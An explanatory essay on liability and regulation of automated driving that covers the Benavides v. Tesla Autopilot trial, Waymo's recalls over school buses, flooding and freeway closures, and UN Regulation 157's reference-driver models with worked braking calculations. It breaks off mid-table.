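On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next. In this order, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and experts the jury would hear.

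The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

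The car's data show that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked for them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. One of the plaintiffs' experts found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, and Tesla's experts' reconstruction placed the Tahoe roughly 40 metres beyond the sign. At 62 mph, the car would cover the total of about 100 metres in under four seconds. By a rough calculation, hard automatic braking when it detected the sign would have stopped it on a dry road, and a loud alert would have given a quick driver barely enough time.

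### What an ordinary driver would expect

Two claims reached the jury, defective design and inadequate warnings. For the design claim, Bloom ruled before trial that plaintiffs in Florida "need only satisfy the consumer expectation test". Florida's test covers foreseeable as well as intended uses, and the plaintiffs did not have to produce a reasonable alternative design. Clune's survey lists Florida among the states that switch to the risk-utility test for complex products, but Bloom relied on a 2015 Florida Supreme Court decision and did not require that test even for Autopilot.

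The evidence about expectations was mixed. In a 2016 commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that year that the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, but also that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching the road was his job.

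In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Bloom considered this a significant number of confused people, but 93 per cent did not make that mistake, and the test concerns the ordinary consumer. However, a driver may know that a car cannot drive itself and still expect it to brake for a parked truck.

### Limits on where Autopilot could run

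The plaintiffs' experts proposed alternative designs, although Florida did not require them to. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers build it for. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but Autosteer also worked on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with cross traffic and pedestrians.

Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, argued that Tesla could easily have made Autosteer unavailable on such roads, because the car already used its location and the class of road to limit its speed. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have imposed the restriction. The NTSB had recommended such a restriction to Tesla and other carmakers after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, and Tesla had not responded.

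In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted its system by location. Cadillac's system was built for hands-free driving, whereas Tesla required hands on the wheel. Under industry guidance, drivers decided when and where to use such features. Tesla added that its cameras followed lane markings and did not depend on maps, so restricting Autopilot to a list of approved roads would have disabled it in places where it was useful.

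The last point is a real disadvantage under the risk-utility test, but it is a weaker argument for roads where Tesla's own manual told drivers not to use the feature. Tesla also did not leave every such decision to the driver, since the car would not engage Autosteer with a seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off.

### Stronger driver monitoring

Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored three warnings, the system locked him out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and restart Autopilot after two and a half minutes on average. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second.

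Moore proposed a one-week suspension instead. Either McGee would have been suspended that night, or the threat of losing Autopilot would have made him more careful. Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, proposed a camera that watches the driver's face. Tesla objected that only four cars had such cameras in 2019 and that its sensor had registered McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. Bloom thought the sensor reading helped the plaintiffs, because a wheel sensor misses a driver who has a hand on the wheel and his head near the floor.

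Tesla later adopted a suspension policy as part of a December 2023 recall of cars with Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had found that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Cummings thought the recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended. Bloom remarked that Tesla could hardly call a suspension useless after introducing one. She was deciding whether Moore could testify, so her remark doesn't show what the jurors thought of the recall.

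The recall is better evidence that the change was feasible than that it worked. A longer lockout is a simple rule, and nothing suggests that it required technology invented after 2019. But NHTSA counted 20 more crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

### Warnings and brakes

The plaintiffs also argued that a car which had detected a stop sign and a parked truck should have sounded an alert or braked. Their expert testimony was weaker on this point. Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated, and Cummings could not specify how Tesla should have redesigned the system. She also could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently.

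Tesla answered that its emergency brake and collision warning responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, as did every other carmaker's in 2019. It said that extending them to objects outside the lane would have caused more braking for threats that weren't there. Tesla also argued that no car of the time could have avoided the crash, and its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year at night against the side of a Tahoe. The plaintiffs objected that the expert had left the test cars' driver-assistance features off. Bloom let the jury see the nighttime tests, but excluded daytime ones in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph.

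This theory would probably have failed under a test that required an alternative design. The district court held that, under the consumer-expectations test, it was enough that a reasonable driver might have expected a warning or braking in time. The choice of test therefore mattered far more for this theory than for those about the road limits or the monitoring, for which the experts proposed specific changes.

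### Was the driver alone to blame?

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He knew the road and had braked at that stop sign dozens of times. He told police that he had looked down for his phone and run the sign. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla said that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

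Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. At that stage she had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could agree with the plaintiffs.

The causal evidence is weak for the seconds in which McGee bent down, since people do that in any car, but it is stronger for the months before. His car had recorded an inattention warning about every ten miles, and he had learned that the penalty lasted a couple of minutes. Tesla had those records and did not change the penalty.

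Leon and Angulo were bystanders, which also helps to explain the result. They had not chosen to use Autopilot, and they could not be blamed for ignoring its manual. By contrast, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash concerned a driver who had been drinking, and Tesla won, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

### The verdict and the appeal

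快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla. That matches Tesla's motion, under which the company would pay $23 million of $69 million in losses. Tesla's share of the compensation the jury awarded was about $43 million, which implies total losses of roughly $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before trial.

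Neither the percentage nor the sum shows which design the jurors found defective. Tesla asked for a new trial if any one of the theories presented to the jurors lacked support in the evidence, which makes sense only if nobody can tell which theory they accepted. The jurors may also have relied partly on the claim about warnings, which included a complaint that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen.

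Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

Much of the argument since then has been about punitive damages. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief arguing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla calculates that limit from its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the $200 million award to about $127 million,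 but a limit based on the full compensatory damages would leave the award unchanged.

The defect finding is also being challenged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies urge the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Tesla similarly argued after trial that if its car was defective, so was almost every car with driver assistance in 2019. Under Florida law, compliance with industry standards is evidence of a safe design but is not conclusive, so this argument is not enough on its own. Tesla can also invoke Florida's statutory state-of-the-art defence.

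The verdict does not necessarily mean that the other 70 models are defective, either. Consumer expectations depend partly on what a company tells its customers, and NHTSA noted that other makers generally used more modest names, such as "assist". This partly supports Geistfeld's worry that a maker can reduce its liability by promising less. But a more modest promise is also a safety measure, since it may keep drivers from looking away from the road.

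### Was the vision system on trial?

Autopilot's cameras relied on trained software to recognise objects, but none of the three design theories required the jury to find that Tesla had trained it badly. The experts proposed a rule about roads, a better check on the driver, and a warning or braking response to objects the car had already detected. None of the opinions that Bloom admitted proposed a retrained model or different training data as the alternative.

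Training entered the case indirectly. Cummings cited a statement in Tesla's manual that only barriers on or near highways would be labelled for the vision system to recognise. She inferred that Autopilot effectively could not detect obstacles on other roads, and proposed preventing its use there. On this argument, a court can treat gaps in a model's training as a known limit, like the load limit of a bridge, and ask why the maker let people use the product beyond it.

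Her inference is hard to reconcile with the record of what the car detected that night. Tesla said the detections came from "shadow mode" software, which collected data for future features and could not steer or brake. If so, the recordings do not show what the software in control had recognised. The plaintiffs did not have to resolve this, because a driver's expectations of the car do not depend on which program failed.

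The plaintiffs did try to use the technology's novelty, suggesting that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects. They would then not have had to argue about design. Bloom called this "specious" and dismissed the claim because nothing showed that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from the one Tesla intended. She did not accept that an AI system departs from its intended design whenever it fails to achieve its maker's goal.

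### Cases with no driver to supervise

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence concerned how Tesla managed the human driver. Driver-monitoring cameras and week-long suspensions would have no use in a car without a driver. Plaintiffs could still propose limits on where the system runs as an alternative design, and the maker could no longer argue that the driver was responsible for choosing the road.

Fault would also be divided differently in a case about a driverless car. McGee's conduct reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by about two-thirds. The maker of a driverless car could still blame a pedestrian or another motorist, but its car would have no driver to blame for looking away.

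If a driverless car hit a parked truck on a road its maker had approved it for, the injured people would be left arguing that the car should have recognised the danger and braked, the theory on which the Benavides experts had least to offer. That might be easy to prove under Florida's test, as Bloom applied it, since almost everyone expects a car with no driver to stop for a stop sign. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the plaintiffs would have to propose a change to the software that recognises objects or decides when to brake, and show that the change would prevent more crashes than it caused through false alarms.

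## The Waymo recalls: how a regulator finds a defect without a specification

A regulator can act against a driverless car without proposing any change to its software. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a carmaker that learns of a safety defect must tell owners, and since 1974 it must also repair the defect at its own expense. If the maker does nothing, NHTSA can order a recall. The Act defines "defect" only as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", so courts had to decide when poor performance counts as a defect.

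### The truck wheels case

The leading decision is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. GM had fitted an optional wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels were breaking. Government investigators suspected a manufacturing fault, while GM blamed owners who overloaded their trucks, often with heavy campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503. Even the higher figure is fewer than two in every thousand wheels GM installed.

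The trial judge ruled for the government, holding that a large number of failures is a defect "regardless of the cause". GM argued that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The appeals court rejected both positions and held that a component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could foresee, such as some overloading, because Congress meant to protect careless owners too. The definition excludes parts that fail from age and wear, and a wheel that collapses under, say, four times its specified load.

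The cause of the failures therefore matters, but the government does not have to prove it. For a part that should last as long as the truck, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, and the maker must then prove that unforeseeable abuse or neglect caused them. The court sent the case back for trial because some of the owners' statements described heavy overloading.

### Applying the test to software

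In a non-binding enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply such rulings to automated driving. It treats software as vehicle equipment, including later updates and the data a computer uses to run, which would presumably cover a trained model. A "significant number" of failures need only be more than trivial. To decide whether a number is significant, the agency considers the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, the component's importance and the severity of the harm. If engineers already know the cause of a hazard in the software, NHTSA can find a defect without any failures.

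The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk. The agency asks whether it is likely to contribute to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. A very small number is enough if the hazard is grave enough, and NHTSA cites for this a 1977 ruling about carburettors that could cause engine fires. Cost also matters, because the judges in the wheels case read "unreasonable" as calling for a commonsense balance between safety and expense, and accepted that manufacturers need not build vehicles that never fail.

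Unlike an injured person in a risk-utility case, NHTSA does not have to identify a better design or tie it to a particular injury, because it judges how a whole class of vehicles performs and awards no damages. The maker develops the better design afterwards, as the remedy. The D.C. Circuit held that findings of fault in damages suits do not control the meaning of "defect" under the Act. By the same logic, a recall does not settle whether a jury should find the product defective.

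Counting failures still requires knowing what counts as a failure, which is obvious when a wheel breaks. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government had only circumstantial evidence of poor performance, which the judges called starkly different from a record full of broken wheels. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus doesn't leave a broken part either, but there are recordings of what it did, and traffic law prohibits it.

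### Stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating how the taxis behaved around school buses. The agency said in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), that it opened the investigation in response to a media report of a single incident.

Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA that December. Its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. According to the filing, this feature began causing the problem after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the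 software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way, so the car moved off.

This resembles the interactions Perrow described, since a courtesy feature and a new prediction method together caused behaviour that neither had caused alone. But it was not hard to diagnose. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Their remedy prioritises staying stopped for a bus over getting out of the way, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

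Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its filing does not include the number of school buses its cars had met, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not include that figure either. NHTSA did not need either figure under the wheels test.

The violations continued. Austin's school district documented 19 and complained that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens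 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the later violations mostly happened between November and March.

A repeat of the behaviour does not prove that the patch failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

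Waymo's filing described the defect as a behaviour, passing stopped school buses, but the company repaired only one cause of it, the interaction that began in August. That repair may well have worked, but it did not stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's review will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

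The flooded-road recall describes only one event. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In the case of the broken wheels, one failure would hardly have counted as a significant number. But Waymo reported a general problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which is that on faster roads its cars may slow for such water without stopping. Every recalled car had this weakness, which is close to the known cause that NHTSA accepts in place of a count of failures.

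Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which requires no change to what the software recognises. The plaintiffs' experts in the Benavides case had proposed the same kind of limit for Tesla's Autopilot. Waymo filed its report 16 days after the event, too soon to show whether the restrictions worked. It was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

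Closed freeway lanes have proved harder to handle. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It changed the priorities, improved recognition of construction zones, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

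By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came days after another update, which Waymo intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

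On 19 November, Waymo filed a new freeway recall and a recall about intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links the intersection recall to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

| Recall | Behaviour | Events reported | Vehicles | Remedy | Afterwards |
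|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Drove on while the bus was still signalling | 12 citations | 3,067 | New software | More violations, at least one with a different apparent cause |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final remedy pending at filing |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Entered construction zones at speed | 13 | 3,871 | New software and more remote assistance | 11 more closed-lane events in October and November |
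| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway trips for now | Final remedy pending |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | 1 collision | 4,488 | New software | Too recent to judge |

The later freeway failures were not surprises, because Waymo knew after June that its cars could enter closed lanes and had already tried to prevent this. The problem may be very hard to solve with current software, but that would make the later incidents unavoidable only if we assume Waymo had to offer freeway service. It could have kept its cars off freeways in October, as it did in November.

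### When the repair is a software update

In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a garage for a new part. Waymo owns its cars and can update them itself. It had finished the school-bus and hand-signal updates before it filed those recalls. In such cases, the recall mainly creates a public record of what went wrong.

A recall also puts a requirement for the cars in writing. Since the school-bus recall, a Waymo car must stay stopped for a signalling bus even if it seems to be in another vehicle's way. Since June 2026, a car must give freeway construction zones higher priority among the hazards it avoids. Waymo wrote these parts of the specification after the incidents, and they are incomplete. For example, the bus rule does not help a car that cannot tell whether the signals are on, which was the problem in Austin on 12 January.

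Updates can also cause new problems, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. The June remedy carries a similar risk, because a car that gives more weight to construction zones may respond less readily to other hazards it used to avoid. In the filing, Waymo does not describe how it tested for this.

Waymo also doesn't explain whether it retrained a model or edited a hand-written rule. Changing the order of priorities may have meant editing a rule, while better recognition of construction zones probably required retraining. The difference affects how far anyone can trust the repair. Engineers can read a rule such as "stay stopped while the arm is out" and check that the code follows it. After retraining, they can only estimate from tests how often the car will behave correctly, and they also have to retest its other behaviour.

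If someone injured by one of these behaviours sued Waymo, the speed of the update would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible. A Waymo committee approved the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025, and installation began six days later. That speed is weaker evidence that the company should have had the fix in August, before it knew of the problem. It takes months to judge whether the fix works, and a simple comparison of citations before and after it would be misleading, because the number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls grew by almost half in a year, schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

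### What a voluntary recall proves

Waymo calls its recalls voluntary. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, presents the school-bus recall as part of holding the highest safety standards. A company might file a recall out of caution, or to end a dispute with a regulator, without believing its product is defective. GM once offered to replace some of its truck wheels "as a matter of customer relations" while denying that anything was wrong with them. Recalls may also put companies that disclose problems at a disadvantage. Waymo reported a defect after one empty car drove into a flooded stretch of road, and a rival that kept quiet about a similar event would have a cleaner record.

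But "voluntary" means only that NHTSA did not order the recall. The Act requires a maker to report a defect once it determines in good faith that the defect relates to safety. The D.C. Circuit found GM's letters to truck owners inadequate partly because they warned about overloading without acknowledging a defect in the wheels. Waymo's filings are much more explicit and list the defect as present in 100 per cent of the covered vehicles. Outside pressure also played a part, since Waymo decided on the school-bus recall more than six weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation.

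The penalties for openness have also been fairly mild. The school-bus recall did not take any cars off the road. California's freeway ban was much more severe, but officials imposed it because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, not because the company was willing to report it. In damages suits, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevent an injured person from using a later repair to prove a defect, although a judge may admit the repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the maker disputes its feasibility.

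The objection is strongest against ranking companies by their number of recalls, because a company that reports readily will look worse than one that does not. The explanations in the filings are more useful than the count. Cameras on Austin's school buses could record Waymo cars driving past, but only Waymo could trace the behaviour to a change in how its software predicted other vehicles' movements.

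## UN Regulation 157: unavoidable crashes defined by a reference driver

A recall begins after problems appear on the road. Europe, Japan and many other places also check vehicles before sale through type approval. A government authority tests and audits a vehicle model, and other countries in the same treaty system accept the result. The authority therefore has to decide in advance which crashes an automated car must avoid. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) bases that decision on a reference driver, a mathematical model of a competent human driver.

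The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver does not have to supervise the system but must take over when prompted. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains what "preventable" means when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal a slower one, and when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate the reference driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, it was preventable and the automated car should have avoided it. If not, the crash was unpreventable by human standards, although the annex adds that machines might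 avoid some of these crashes.

UN Regulation 157 gives a learned system something close to a specification, at least for three situations. It defines what the car must achieve, so nobody has to specify how the software should recognise a lane change.

### One cut-in, step by step

The annex gives these values for the first of its two reference drivers when another car cuts in:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
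| The other car counts as cutting in | When its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 seconds |
| Maximum braking on a dry road | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
| Time for the brakes to reach that maximum | 0.6 seconds |

This driver can brake but not steer, and brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

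Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car, doing a steady 40 km/h, starts to move into its lane. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. If the brakes worked at full force immediately, the reference driver would need a gap of

v × t + v² ÷ 2a,

where v is the closing speed, t the total delay and a the braking. The two delays add up to 1.15 seconds, in which the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres. Matching the slower car's speed takes another 2.0 metres, so the driver needs 8.4 metres in all. But the brakes take 0.6 seconds to build up, and including that raises the figure to 10.0 metres.

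| Total delay (seconds) | Gap needed, ignoring brake build-up | Gap needed, including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4.0 m | 5.5 m |
| 0.8 | 6.5 m | 8.0 m |
| 1.15 (the reference driver) | 8.4 m | 10.0 m |
| 1.5 | 10.4 m | 11.9 m |
| 2.0 | 13.1 m | 14.7 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds a little over half a metre to the distance needed to avoid a crash. If the other car cuts in nine metres ahead, the crash counts as unpreventable under the full model. It would count as preventable if the model left out the brake build-up or if the delay were 0.18 seconds shorter. People's reaction times vary by much more than 0.18 seconds.

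The label also doesn't reflect how severe the crash is. With a nine-metre gap, the reference driver would still hit the other car, but at a closing speed of about 14 km/h instead of 20. An automated car that didn't brake at all would hit harder, yet the crash would get the same "unpreventable" label. The regulation separately requires the system to minimise risk even when it cannot avoid a collision.

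The annex is only guidance, but the main text contains a binding formula for cut-ins, which allows a delay of just 0.35 seconds and assumes braking at 6 m/s². The delay is counted from a later point, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line, and the formula applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the system would have to avoid a crash if the gap at that point was more than 4.5 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts across from a 3.5-metre lane at one metre per second, the gap would have been about 8.8 metres when the reference driver first noticed it. The binding rule therefore requires the system to avoid some crashes that the reference driver, who needs a gap of ten metres, could not.

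Both calculations take the automated car's earlier behaviour as given. In the annex's simulations of the other two situations, a reference driver who follows two seconds behind avoids every crash, even when the vehicle in front brakes at 1 g. A crash of that kind can be unpreventable only if the automated car was following less than two seconds behind, and its makers chose that distance.

### Do reference drivers drive like careful people?

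The second reference driver in the annex predicts both cars' paths and brakes gently at first, at up to 4 m/s², then at up to 6 m/s² if the danger becomes critical. An authority may take guidance from either driver, and the same crash can count as unavoidable under one but not the other.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the volunteer's braking with that of each simulated driver, while the other car repeated its recorded path.

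The first reference driver braked in 34 of the events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the person had. The median difference was half a second. The reference driver crashed three times, when the other car moved sideways quickly. A person reacts faster to a car that swerves than to one that drifts, but this model always waits until the other car has moved a fixed distance, and then waits a fixed time, before braking.

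The second driver never crashed. It usually braked earlier than the person, by a median of 0.7 seconds, and in five events by more than two seconds. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. In earlier research on ordinary motorway traffic, it also braked for cars that never left their lanes.

The sample slightly favours the humans, because the researchers tested the models only on crashes that people had avoided. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was average or somewhat worse at driving, so a model of a "competent and careful" driver should have done at least as well as they did.

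An authority that used the slow driver as the benchmark would excuse a maker for some crashes that ordinary people avoid, while one that used the anticipating driver might blame a car for failing to react to a small drift that no sensible person would have noticed. Thirty-eight events are enough to show that the models differ from people, but too few to measure how often the difference would change a verdict.

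### The child in Santa Monica

Neither reference driver has legal force in the United States, which has not joined the treaty behind Regulation 157. Waymo has developed its own reference driver, called NIEON, which is not impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. NIEON's response time depends on how the situation unfolds instead of being a fixed delay, so it reacts faster to a sudden, unmistakable danger than to one that becomes clear gradually. This addresses the main weakness Olleja and colleagues found in the first UN model. NIEON also sets a higher standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks away.

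On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last car in a queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly, emerging from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries.

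Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as demonstrating the system's value. The car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo reports that in its "peer-reviewed model" a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the car and the simulated driver braked equally hard, at the UN model's 7.6 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph means the car started braking a little under 0.3 seconds earlier. That is a plausible advantage for a computer. But Waymo ran the comparison itself and has an interest in the result, and its statement doesn't include the inputs others would need to check the 14 mph figure.

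The comparison also starts with the car already doing 17 mph. Driving 2 mph slower would have helped more than the faster reaction did. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the same braking would have stopped the car just before it reached her, provided she had stepped out at the same distance ahead of it.

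NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, focuses on this earlier period. The agency is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. We can't determine that from a model of how quickly an attentive driver reacts. Measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that school at 8:30 a.m. would be more useful. They might favour Waymo, since 17 mph was well below the speed limit where the crash happened, but the company's statement does not mention any such measurements.

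Regulation 157 separates the two questions better. A system must avoid preventable collisions and also show "anticipatory behaviour" to reduce risk before a situation becomes critical. The regulation specifies the reference driver's reactions precisely but does not quantify anticipatory behaviour, so the authority must judge whether a system is cautious enough.

### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved rules for a much wider range of automated vehicles, including those without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Makers must also keep an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, record safety data in each vehicle and report on performance after sale.

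In countries that use type approval, draft Regulation No. 185 cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified these countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Regulation 157 supplies two reference drivers and their parameters, but the new rules may leave more of the definition to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the official guidance, under which the competent and careful driver is a "general concept". Each manufacturer would explain how it defined that driver and accounted for national differences. It could use a simulated driver, rules of good driving behaviour or a combination, with no approach presumed better.

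This flexibility makes sense for systems that will meet far more than three situations, since nobody has a validated model of a careful driver for all of them. But it lets a company choose the benchmark its own product has to beat, so an authority would have to examine the model driver as closely as the car. In the cut-in example, a company that justified a delay of 1.5 seconds instead of 1.15 would reclassify every preventable crash with a gap between 10.0 and 11.9 metres as unpreventable.

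### Judging the whole fleet

The reference driver test applies to one crash at a time. Regulation 157 also defines unreasonable risk more broadly, as an overall risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to attempt a similar comparison using real crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo that compare the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues of insurance claims in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

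| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
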